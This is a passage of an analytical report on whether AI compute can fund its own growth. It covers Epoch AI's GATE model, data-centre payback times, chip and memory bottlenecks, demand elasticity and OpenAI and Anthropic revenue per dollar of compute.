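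Uncertainty has a larger effect. If investors also think there is a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks, initial investment falls from 24% of world output to about 15%. GATE assumes that the most optimistic possibility investors consider is the true one, so once automation passes 30%, they learn that their doubts were mistaken and invest more. The simulation therefore shows how doubt delays investment but does not cover the case where the doubts are correct.

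The last change prevents workers from moving to other tasks when AI takes over their own. This is more restrictive than any real labour market, and it makes the remaining human tasks a tighter bottleneck. By the formula above, a pace of automation that would otherwise produce 20% growth produces about 12%.

With all three changes, growth still reaches 12% when AI has automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak, and becomes explosive around full automation. Potlogea and Ho take this as evidence that the result is robust, but Epoch AI warns in its documentation that GATE is likely to predict poorly "close to and after full automation". For example, training compute falls to zero once AI can do every human task, because further training has no purpose in the model. The claim about 12% growth is therefore better supported than the claim that growth still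 becomes explosive.

### The implausible early years

GATE's most ridiculed forecast is 23% growth in 2027. The hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* treated it as the model's headline claim and were astonished by it. Potlogea and Ho consider the number extremely unlikely to prove correct. The model's forecast of $25 trillion in AI investment in 2025 has already proved wrong, since actual spending was far lower.

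Epoch AI explains that the planner chooses the best path from the start of the simulation, so the first years may not resemble the actual economy. The planner does not have to persuade lenders or wait for evidence that AI works. This explains why GATE's starting point is wrong, but the error also affects the later dates, because a world that invests 1% of output instead of 24% will take longer to reach any given level of automation.

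Potlogea and Ho argue that the gap is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They suggest that firms may capture only a small part of the benefits or may fear regulation and heavy taxes, and that investors may underestimate changes unlike anything they have experienced. But Potlogea and Ho accept that GATE could be wrong in ways that investors can see, and they cannot say which explanation matters most. An obvious possible error is GATE's assumption that AI can do every task without robots, which Epoch AI itself connects to the unrealistic investment figure. If that assumption is wrong, compute alone is worth much less.

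### One planner in place of many firms

A planner who cares about the whole world counts every benefit of AI as a return on investment. The planner would count all $200 of the work saved by the $20 subscription in the earlier example. GATE therefore has no counterpart to the capture share, except for the wedge on research. It does not need one to finance the loop, because the planner can direct any part of world output into compute.

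Epoch AI chose this approach to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete. Golub considers it a reasonable starting point. He notes that if markets are complete enough, competing firms would reach the same outcome as the planner, except for the effects of research benefits that spill over to others. As the easiest improvement, he recommends adding taxes and subsidies to the model that make private returns differ from social ones.

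Such changes would not necessarily reduce investment. Golub notes that firms competing for a monopoly may invest too much to strengthen their claim on later profits. Firms also ignore some of the harm AI could do, so the planner's solution may call for more AI development than is good for society.

Because GATE has no markets, it also has no wages, interest rates or share prices. Epoch AI regards this as an important gap because market prices depend on expectations and could be used to test the model well before AI had visibly changed economic growth.

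### Technology and tasks that do not change

GATE keeps all technology outside AI constant, so AI cannot speed up research in medicine, materials or energy. Epoch AI expects this to make GATE's growth figures too low. Adding such research would often make growth accelerate towards a singularity, and a planner cannot compare paths on which future consumption is unlimited. Keeping other technology constant makes the problem solvable, but it also rules out much of the acceleration that other models produce.

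Some AI researchers make a similar complaint about software. Potlogea and Ho explain that in GATE, AI can improve its own algorithms many times over within a year only if the whole economy grows by more than 1,000% at the same time. The input to research in GATE is money, so better AI speeds up research mainly by making the world richer.

Other factors that GATE omits would slow growth. Golub's main concern is that GATE keeps the elasticity between tasks fixed. He cites work by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs in which AI first makes experienced workers more valuable by doing their routine tasks, and later replaces or supervises them. Many of GATE's results might change if the elasticity varied over time or between parts of the economy, or if new kinds of human work appeared. Golub also calls the assumptions about adjustment costs and the cost of running models controversial.

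Training may also hit a physical limit. Even if extra running compute helps as much as it can, full automation requires a training run of about 10^34 effective operations. If software can improve at most 10,000-fold, the run needs at least 10^30 physical operations. Epoch AI cites research by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training between 10^28 and 10^31 operations. GATE doesn't include this limit, and it assumes that developers never run short of training data.

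### What a simulation can establish

GATE shows that one set of assumptions is enough to produce very fast growth, even with human bottlenecks and a steeply rising cost of compute. Someone who accepts the automation function and expects plentiful investment cannot rule out rapid growth just because some tasks still need people. They would have to argue that automation will advance more slowly, or that AI labour will be scarce or expensive. The simulation cannot settle those questions because their answers are among its inputs.

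Agreement between Davidson's model and GATE adds less support than it seems to, because the models share inputs. GATE uses Davidson's range of compute over which automation rises and his estimate of the return to hardware research. Both models also rely on Cotra's work, which draws on comparisons with brains and evolution, for the compute that full automation requires. If those comparisons are misleading, both models give the wrong dates.

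GATE is too complicated to solve exactly, so a computer searches for the best plan by making repeated small improvements. The search can fail for some parameter values, so Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the parameters slightly and see whether the result persists.

Potlogea and Ho conclude that no one should be nearly certain either way about whether explosive growth will happen this century. Testing GATE more closely is difficult because Epoch AI disclaims its accuracy for the first years of a run and for the period around full automation. Economists could test it against the years in between, but only if they can measure what share of tasks AI can do and how much that share rises with each increase in training compute.

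## Engineering estimates of how fast compute can pay for more compute

The speed of reinvestment depends on payback time, which is how long a chip takes to earn back its cost, and replication time, which is how long industry needs to supply another one. The longer of the two limits how fast the stock of chips can grow, unless investors advance the money. For example, a chip that pays for itself in two months can't double the stock in two months if its successor takes a year to arrive. Faster production also makes little difference to an owner who is still paying for the last order.

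### What a gigawatt costs and earns

The industry measures data centres by their electrical power. A typical American AI data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Its payback time in years is therefore

$38 billion / (yearly revenue − $0.9 billion)

One measure of revenue is the rent AI developers pay for hardware. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025 while its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is about $13 billion per gigawatt of average capacity. Newer contracts cost far more. According to a post on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about twice the spot price for short-term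 rental. If each chip and its share of the other equipment draw about 2 kilowatts, a gigawatt would power 500,000 chips and earn $49 billion a year at Google's rate.

The post also considers an AI system that matches a human software engineer and runs on the equivalent of one H100, an older Nvidia chip. At current salaries, that H100 should rent for more than $250,000 a year, or 15 times its spot rental price. OpenAI's data centres held the equivalent of about 900,000 H100s per gigawatt at the end of 2025.

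| Basis for the rent | Yearly revenue per gigawatt | Payback at constant rent | Payback if rent falls 23% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's average bill in 2025 | $13 billion | 3.1 years | Never |
| Spot price in 2026 | $25 billion | 1.6 years | 2.1 years |
| Google's contract with SpaceX | $49 billion | 9 months | 11 months |
| A software engineer's pay | $224 billion | 2 months | 2 months |

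The last column allows for competition from newer chips. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so an old chip's rental price has to fall 23% a year to stay competitive. At that rate, revenue in the first row drops below running costs after about ten years, when the data centre is still just short of earning back its price. This is somewhat too pessimistic, because buildings and power equipment outlast the chips. Epoch AI's earlier *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* attributes $14 billion of the $44 billion cost per gigawatt to buildings and power equipment.

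The first three rows show how quickly the owner of the hardware recovers its cost. They do not show that AI's work pays for the hardware, since developers cover part of their rent with investors' money. The last row is based on the value of the work, but it assumes that salaries do not fall when one gigawatt adds 900,000 engineers to a worldwide profession of about 30 million.

### Chip life and the value of an agent's work

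Epoch AI converts the cost of a gigawatt into a yearly figure that includes running costs and a return for investors. Its main estimate is $8.5 billion, which is consistent with a chip life of about five years. The yearly cost rises to $13 billion if the chips last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. McKinsey assumes they last four years, according to MUFG's *Projected 5 Year AI CapEx Spend Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025).

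Whether AI's work could cover such costs depends on how much work the hardware can do. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) start from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory attached to AI chips, from 2025 through 2027. They calculate how many chips that memory could equip and multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model, like those behind coding assistants. They estimate that the hardware could run 33 million to 171 million agents using today's most capable models. Because agents work nights and weekends, they would work as many hours as roughly 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With the more efficient DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents.

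An investment of $3 trillion would pay for about 79 gigawatts of the chips and their data centres. That sum is plausible, given that AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year.

| Chip life | Full yearly cost | Cost per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $1.03 trillion | $0.70–$3.60 |
| 5 years | $0.67 trillion | $0.45–$2.30 |
| 7 years | $0.55 trillion | $0.37–$1.90 |

These hourly costs apply only if every chip runs agents all the time. Li and Bye assume that only 20% of compute serves paying customers, with the rest going to research, training and other uses. Each paid hour then has to bring in five times as much, or $2.20 to $11.60 with a five-year chip life. An American knowledge worker costs far more, but an hour of an agent's time may be worth less than an hour of a person's.

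Li and Bye calculate that at current prices the paying fifth would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year, which would repay the $3 trillion in 7 to 14 months. But customers may not buy that much. Leading developers' revenue has grown about fivefold a year, and on that trend it would reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Payback would then take just over three years, even if all revenue after running costs went toward the hardware. The investment would narrowly lose money if the chips lasted three years. If they lasted five, it would leave about $330 billion a year for salaries, other costs and profit.

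Improvements in new chips give mixed evidence about how long old ones stay useful. The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch AI figures in which Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200, on an index of how many agents a chip can serve. The next generation should increase capacity by a further factor of only about 2.2. The index measures potential, and in a test with one large model the GB300 achieved about half of its calculated output. Scarcity can also keep old chips profitable. Spot prices for compute rose by more than 40% after February 2026, whereas obsolescence alone would have lowered them.

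### How long the next chip takes

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, a doubling time of less than eight months. At OpenAI's average rent for that year, hardware had a payback time of 3.1 years, so the stock would have taken about two years to double even if owners had reinvested all their rental income after running costs. Falling chip prices accounted for a small part of the difference, and outside money and profits from other businesses accounted for most of it. By mid-2026, the capital spending of five large cloud companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations, but an Epoch AI case study of Anthropic concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute.

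Production is the more pressing limit. A new chip factory takes around two years to build. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Chips also don't earn revenue until they are running, which Epoch AI assumes is one or two quarters after they are sold.

These delays set a limit on growth that higher earnings can only partly overcome. Suppose owners reinvest all their net earnings at constant prices, nothing depreciates, and each order takes T years to start work. The chips that arrive today were then paid for by the smaller stock of T years ago. If payback takes P years, the growth rate g satisfies

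g·e^(gT) = 1/P

The table shows the resulting doubling times.

| Payback time | No delay | Six-month delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 years | 2.1 years | 2.5 years | 3.3 years |
| 1.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.4 years | 2.1 years |
| 9 months | 7 months | 10 months | 1.4 years |
| 2 months | 6 weeks | 4 months | 9 months |

Cutting the payback time from 1.6 years to two months makes the compute stock double almost ten times as fast if there is no delay, but less than three times as fast if there is a two-year delay. Better AI shortens the payback time immediately, but shortens the delay only if it can speed up construction and manufacturing.

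### Where a dollar of investment goes

Roughly two thirds of the cost of a data centre is computing equipment, and companies such as Nvidia that design the chips keep much of that money. Little goes to the firms that would have to expand production. The research firm Bernstein estimates in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* that chip factories, memory makers and the suppliers of factory equipment each get 3–4% of the data centre's total cost, or about $1 billion per gigawatt.

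Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips designed by other firms. TSMC makes the logic dies that do the calculations and controls CoWoS, the packaging process that joins them to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. They could obtain more logic dies by outbidding makers of phones and computers, but they were already using almost all the packaging and memory.

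The main bottleneck in chip supply has moved several times. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* identifies it as packaging in late 2024 and early 2025. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* reports that packaging capacity was catching up by mid-2026, but chip delivery times had not shortened because memory had become the bottleneck. Nvidia approved three suppliers of its newest memory in June, but early estimates gave SK Hynix 60–70% of the orders. Capacity on TSMC's most advanced production lines also became scarcer. According to I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*, Nvidia had reserved capacity and materials early, while competitors such as Google were slower to secure critical parts. A company with plenty of money can still have to wait behind one that ordered earlier.

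Memory made up 63% of the cost of AI chip components at the end of 2025, up from 52% in early 2024. Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* explains that making more is difficult because a wafer of high-bandwidth memory takes as much factory capacity as three wafers of ordinary server memory. Micron expects memory shortages to worsen in 2027 and 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*.

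Buildings and power supplies have expanded quickly at the largest sites. The record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Installation has become faster too. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to get delivered hardware running in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of the year.

Electricity is cheap compared with chips. At the prices and usage Epoch AI assumes, a gigawatt of equipment uses about $0.6 billion of electricity a year, so doubling the price of electricity would raise the equipment's full yearly cost by only 7%. McKinsey estimates that building generation and transmission costs $2.2 billion to $3.2 billion per gigawatt. At the 2026 spot price for chips, a gigawatt of idle equipment loses about $2 billion of revenue a month. A developer could therefore pay twice the normal price for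 a power supply and still make more money if it arrived seven weeks sooner. Power slows the loop mainly when turbines, transformers or grid connections are unavailable at any reasonable price.

### When demand raises the price of compute

If the AI industry doubles its spending while production stays the same, it gets the same number of chips at twice the price. GATE represents this supply limit with adjustment costs that rise steeply with the speed of expansion. Economists usually describe it with the elasticity of supply, ε, the percentage by which production increases when the price rises by 1%.

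In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, the amount of text that AI systems process grows about tenfold a year, as a rough measure of demand. The capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold. Suppose demand at constant prices really rises tenfold, supply at constant prices rises 3.4-fold, and buyers cut their purchases by 1% for every 1% increase in price. The price then has to rise by a factor of

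(10/3.4)^(1/(1+ε))

| Elasticity of supply (ε) | Price after a year | Quantity after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 times | 3.4 times |
| 0.2 | 2.5 times | 4.1 times |
| 1 | 1.7 times | 5.8 times |
| 5 | 1.2 times | 8.4 times |

Spending grows tenfold in every row, but the compute it buys grows between 3.4-fold and 8.4-fold. The rest of the money goes to the owners of scarce chips or the means of making them. Those profits could pay for new factories, so supply should respond more over five years than over one.

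Prices rose less in 2026 than the low elasticities imply, but that does not prove supply is flexible. Token counts, the usual measure of text processed, overstate the growth in demand for chips. On the platform OpenRouter, more than 85% of the tokens that agents use come from stored prompts, which take far less computation to process than new text. People also use more tokens because models have become cheaper to run. And developers ration access instead of raising every price. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes how Anthropic made subscribers' sessions use up their limits faster at peak hours.

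The Dwarkesh Podcast post forecasts much higher prices if AI systems learn to do an engineer's work before production can catch up. It breaks the threefold yearly growth of compute into three factors: 1.4 from better chip technology, 1.2 from new factories and 1.8 from chip production shifted from phones and other devices to AI. The contribution from new factories cannot rise much before 2030 because they need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and are in short supply. The shift from other devices is also limited, because AI already takes about 60% of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometre process and should take 86% by the end of 2027. Without that shift, compute would grow only 1.7-fold a year and take 16 months to double instead of less than eight.

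The post acknowledges that predictions of scarcity have often failed. The ecologist Paul Ehrlich lost a bet that the prices of a basket of metals would rise during the 1980s. Benedict Evans' *Ways to think about token pricing* calls the current shortage temporary, because at least a trillion dollars of data-centre investment is on the way and models are quickly becoming more efficient. Evans attributes the shortage in the first half of 2026 to sudden demand from a single use, software development. On this view, AI models could become a low-margin commodity, which would lengthen the payback time even as chips became easier to buy.

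The two views differ mainly in their time horizon. Memory and lithography limit chip production for the next few years, but prices can fall later if suppliers build enough factories. A fast reinvestment loop requires both a short payback time and elastic supply, which are less likely to occur together when chips are scarce. Scarcity lets existing owners earn their money back quickly, but new buyers pay a price that already reflects those earnings.

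### The leading labs' share of world compute

Leading developers have increased their compute faster than the world's supply of chips has grown by taking a larger share of that supply. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. Even with xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta included, the total is probably below half. The rest runs other companies' models and services, such as the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

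If two developers start with 20% of world compute and their combined share grows 33% a year, it reaches 40% in about two and a half years and over 80% in five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world builds chips. Epoch AI calculates that continuing to quadruple their compute every year would require AI investment to more than double annually, even with better chips. Doubling every year from about $1 trillion in 2027 would bring investment to $8 trillion in 2030, or about 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI greatly accelerates the economy.

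Even if investment stopped growing, the stock of compute would still expand for years. But a developer's recent growth overstates how fast reinvestment could expand compute across the whole sector, because part of that growth came from compute that would otherwise have gone to someone else.

### Robots that build chip factories

The limits so far assume that people build the chips with today's equipment. Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, ask what would happen if robots could build chip factories, and more robots, without human help. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson and colleagues compare three feedback loops: better software, better chip designs and more chip production. They measure each by r, the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles. Growth accelerates if r is above one.

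| Loop | Estimate of r | Chance that it accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 1 | 50% |
| Chip technology | About 4 | 65% |
| Chip production | "Robustly above 1" | 80% |

The argument for chip production is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which makes r equal to one. If the robots also improve their own technology at all, r is above one. The estimates come from a rough research note and leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

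The argument is more fragile than "robustly" suggests, because scarce materials lower r. If land, ore and other inputs that robots cannot multiply account for 5% of costs, doubling everything else raises output by only about 0.95 of a doubling. For r to exceed one, better technology has to contribute more than the missing 0.05. Davidson and colleagues expect it to, pointing out that innovation has historically more than made up for scarcer raw materials. Even so, an r slightly above one would produce very gradual acceleration, and it does not determine how long the first doubling takes.

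In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect physical production to accelerate later than AI research and more slowly at first. In the first of their three stages, AI directs human workers. They roughly estimate that more productive workers would double physical output, better-run organisations would triple it and additional manual workers would double it again, an increase of about tenfold in total. The second stage is autonomous robot factories, and the third is nanotechnology, machines that build objects at the scale of molecules. By then, they argue, the amount of physical labour could double in days or weeks.

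AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* makes a separate estimate for the robot stage, using input-output tables in which the US government records what every industry buys from every other. It estimates that the physical output of a fully automated economy would double roughly every year. The approach resembles von Neumann's model of a self-reproducing economy. In a Forethought interview, the author says the result holds even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

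A rough check with the US figures used earlier gives a somewhat slower result. The economy produces about $0.36 a year for each dollar of capital. If machines did all the work, owners reinvested everything and 5% of capital wore out each year, capital would double in 2.2 years. Doubling it in one year would require about twice as much output per dollar of capital. Eliminating wages would not be enough to achieve this, but it may be possible because automated factories could run day and night and much of today's capital is housing.

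The world economy now doubles roughly every 15 years, so doubling every year would be a large change. Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* notes that earlier transitions were even larger, with doubling times falling from a quarter of a million years among foragers to about a thousand years under farming, and then to 15 years with industry. Two transitions are weak evidence for a third, but they show that a long-standing growth rate can be exceeded.

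Doubling times fall to weeks only if learning continues over many doublings. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and experience makes each later one 20% shorter than the one before. The tenth doubling then takes seven weeks and the twentieth takes five days. All twenty together take less than five years and multiply the number of robots by about a million. If learning stopped after the fifth doubling, later ones would take about five months each.

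Limits on energy and materials could end the process much earlier. An economy that doubled every year would reach Erdil and Besiroglu's hundredfold limit on output in less than seven years, and one that doubled every week in less than seven weeks. Such fast growth could last only if each unit of output required far less energy and material. In the Forethought interview, the researcher who made the input-output estimate argues that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier, and that a fast-growing economy would prefer cheap, disposable infrastructure to buildings designed to last for decades.

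Construction time is a more immediate objection. An economy that would double every year if factories appeared instantly takes about two years to double if each factory takes two years to build. Automation might shorten construction, but robots cannot replicate faster than the slowest input they need can be produced, which could be a memory chip or a lithography machine. AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* criticises the idea that humanoid robots will simply replace people in factories, because it overlooks the complexity of manufacturing. The essay still predicts that AI will greatly expand production, through machines that do not look or work like people. A doubling time for robots is therefore of little use for estimating compute growth unless it accounts for the whole chip supply chain.

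## Company records on output per unit of compute

However quickly factories can supply chips, reinvestment produces steady growth only if new chips earn as much as the old ones did. In the expression s·a − δ, this means that *a*, the value of the yearly output from a dollar of compute, stays constant as the stock of compute grows. A data centre of twice the size can do twice the work, but its owner's income doubles only if buyers pay the same price for the extra work.

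According to figures the companies published, OpenAI's revenue grew in step with its computing capacity from 2023 to 2025, while Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute nearly quadrupled in the year to mid-2026. Neither company's figures isolate the effect of adding one more chip, because the models, customers and chips all changed at the same time.

### When extra output lowers the price

Suppose each unit of compute, C, does a fixed amount of work, and the owner sells all of it. To sell more, the owner has to lower the price. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. (In the previous section the same letter stood for the elasticity of supply.) The price P and the revenue R then follow

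P ∝ C^(−1/ε) and R ∝ C^(1−1/ε)

The revenue from one more unit of compute is the average revenue per unit multiplied by 1 − 1/ε.

| Elasticity of demand (ε) | Price after compute doubles | Revenue after compute doubles | Earnings of the next chip, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 times | 0.5 times | Negative |
| 1 | 0.5 times | Unchanged | 0% |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 1.41 times | 50% |
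| 5 | 0.87 times | 1.74 times | 80% |
| Infinite | Unchanged | 2 times | 100% |

Only the last row satisfies the constant-output assumption. At ε = 2, doubling compute brings in 41% more revenue, and a fixed reinvestment rate leads to a plateau. Take the fastest example from the start of the report, in which a dollar of compute yields $1.50, owners reinvest half and 25% of the stock wears out each year. If C starts at one, the stock now follows

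dC/dt = 0.75·√C − 0.25·C

| Years | Compute at a constant price | Compute at ε = 2 | Growth rate at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 12 | 3.7 | 14% |
| 10 | 148 | 5.9 | 6% |
| 20 | 22,000 | 8.0 | 1.4% |

The stock never exceeds nine times its original size, and revenue never more than triples. In general, the stock levels off at (s·a/δ)^ε times its starting size. With ε = 5 that would be 243 times, so more elastic demand greatly delays the end of growth but doesn't prevent it.

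Two changes can keep the stock growing. Better models and new uses can increase what customers would buy at a given price, say at a rate d, and the price of compute can fall, say at a rate h. In the long run the stock then grows at

g = d + ε·h

The reinvestment rate does not appear in this formula, so, as in Solow's model, saving more gives the owner a larger stock but does not change the stock's eventual growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, which indicates the size of the second term. With ε = 2 and no growth in demand, the stock could grow by 69% a year and revenue by 30%. For revenue to triple every year, as OpenAI's did, demand also has to grow very fast.

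### OpenAI from 2023 to 2025

Friar gives OpenAI's capacity in gigawatts and its annual recurring revenue, which is current subscription and usage revenue scaled up to a year.

| Year | Capacity | Annual recurring revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | About 1.9 GW | Over $20 billion | About $10.5 billion |

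Revenue per gigawatt was almost constant while capacity grew nine- or tenfold. OpenAI's full-year 2025 revenue gives a similar figure, since $13 billion divided by an average capacity of about 1.25 gigawatts is $10.4 billion per gigawatt. The close fit is partly luck, because the starting capacity is rounded to 0.2 gigawatts and could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25. Revenue per gigawatt could therefore have risen by about 30% over the two years or fallen by about 20%.

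Gigawatts measure electrical power, and each generation of chips does more calculations per watt. If OpenAI's chips did 40% more calculations per gigawatt each year, an assumption for illustration, its capacity to calculate grew almost 19-fold from 2023 to 2025, and its revenue per calculation fell by nearly half. OpenAI's record looks like constant returns when compute is measured in gigawatts, but like the demand curve above with ε a little below five when it is measured in calculations.

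Dollars of compute are a better unit for reinvestment, because owners buy chips with dollars. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, so it earned about 80 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. Power is an acceptable proxy for cost over a few years, because rent per gigawatt changes more slowly than calculations per gigawatt. It would become a poor proxy if scarcity doubled the rent, as in Google's contract with SpaceX.

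Better models complicate the comparison further, because ChatGPT in 2025 could do things that no one could buy in 2023. If OpenAI had kept selling its 2023 models to the same customers with 9.5 times as much capacity, its revenue at an elasticity of two would have been about $6 billion instead of $20 billion. The actual figures fit an infinite elasticity, but they fit an elasticity of two just as well if better models and new customers raised demand at constant prices about tenfold. Three pairs of capacity and revenue figures are therefore not enough to separate the effect of added capacity from that of higher demand.

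Revenue also differs from output, because companies can pass efficiency gains on to customers as lower prices. Revenue per gigawatt can therefore stay roughly constant even if useful work per gigawatt increases greatly.

Finally, capacity is used for both research and serving customers, and Friar does not give the split. A developer that raised the customers' share from 30% to 60% could double its revenue per gigawatt without any chip becoming more productive. It could do this only once, and with less capacity for research, its later models would probably be worse.

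### Does compute produce revenue, or revenue compute?

Friar writes that OpenAI's ability to serve customers "directly tracks available compute" and believes that more compute would have brought in customers and revenue faster. Ord accepts the figures but finds the match between compute and revenue suspiciously good. He thinks revenue growth more likely determined how much compute OpenAI could afford. Pricing could also produce the two parallel curves, because a company that wants market share might charge just enough for its revenue to grow as fast as its investment.

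Part of Ord's case comes from scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises. The exponent is about −0.05, so a developer has to double compute 20 times to halve the error. For revenue to triple whenever compute triples, the exponent relating revenue to compute must be close to one. Ord finds it hard to believe that this exponent would stay near one while the industry moved from larger training runs to reinforcement learning and to models that use more compute on each answer. He also doubts that ten times the compute in one of those years would have produced ten times the revenue.

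The scaling-law comparison is weaker than the argument about causes. A small drop in prediction error can make a model useful enough to sell. Developers also use extra chips to serve more people, and if customers are waiting, twice the chips can serve twice as many of them at the same price. Ord's doubt about a sudden tenfold increase is harder to answer, because the number of waiting customers is limited.

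Long lead times rule out the simplest version of reverse causation. Friar notes that securing compute requires commitments years in advance, so revenue in 2025 cannot have paid for much of the capacity that came into use that year. But investors could have funded that capacity because they expected the revenue. If so, the parallel curves mostly show that OpenAI forecast its sales well. Testing whether compute drives revenue would require a large change in compute unrelated to demand, or a change in demand when compute was already fixed. Anthropic's record in 2026 comes close to the second case.

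### Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 in the prospectus for a planned share sale. The amounts in the first three rows are from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and the ratios follow from them.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14 times |
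| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8 times |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3 times |
| Revenue per dollar of all compute | $0.50 | $1.82 | 3.7 times |
| Revenue per dollar of serving cost | $1.14 | $6.84 | 6 times |

Quarterly revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. In that last quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, revenue was nearly 15 times what it had been a year earlier (up 1,368%), while compute costs were four times as high (up 300%). More chips alone cannot explain this, because in the demand model four times the compute brings in at most four times the revenue, so something else raised revenue by a further factor of at least 3.7.

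Anthropic did not achieve this by taking compute away from research. The share of its compute spending that went to serving paying customers fell from about 44% to at most 27%. These figures measure cost rather than chip use, and Anthropic runs its chips as one pool without disclosing how it divides them, but the fall is too large for small accounting changes to reverse.

Anthropic's revenue accounting inflates its figures somewhat. When customers buy Claude through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). Partner fees and marketing together came to about 19% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Even if all of that were commission, subtracting it would leave about $1.47 of revenue per dollar of compute, almost three times the unadjusted figure for 2025.

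The timing of compute orders explains more of the jump. Anthropic links the jump to having bought capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. It therefore ordered its spring 2026 compute around the first half of 2025, when its revenue was running at one to three billion dollars a year. If a developer orders enough compute for revenue to triple each year and revenue instead grows tenfold a year, then after 18 months each unit of compute earns about six times what the developer planned. Such a gain mostly reflects an error in the forecast and is weak evidence about returns to scale.

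The extra demand seems to have come from better models, above all in software. You and Bye date the acceleration to about the time of Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, when coding agents became markedly more useful. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic had under 1,000 customers with yearly bills of $100,000 or more a year ago and has almost 12,000 today. Some of them left OpenAI, but switching between the two companies cannot account for the boom, because their combined revenue also grew. It rose about threefold in 2024, more than fourfold in 2025, and from a run rate of $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August.

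Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. If so, an extra chip in early 2026 could have served waiting customers at the going price and earned about as much as the average chip used for serving. This is the best evidence in either company's records for constant returns at the margin, but it applies only while demand exceeds the developer's available compute.

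Efficiency gains can raise an AI company's output per dollar of compute without raising its revenue. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and that the company preserved its margins. Serving cost per task must then have fallen by a similar percentage, so a dollar of compute now completes about two thirds more tasks. Revenue per dollar of compute has not risen, and total revenue from this work will fall unless customers buy two thirds more of it.

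#### After the summer

Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, according to Bloomberg figures cited by the blogger Zvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It had grown almost 150% in the second quarter. Zvi attributes the slowdown to Anthropic's models comparing less well with OpenAI's, and he expects growth to pick up again.

A quarterly revenue rise of 45% still amounts to more than fourfold growth a year, but it may not have kept pace with compute. The accounts imply that compute costs grew by about two thirds between the first and second quarters. If they did so again, revenue per compute dollar fell from $2.08 to about $1.80. If compute grew at the slower, fourfold annual pace of the year as a whole, the ratio barely changed. In both cases, the ratio's steep rise of the preceding year had stopped.

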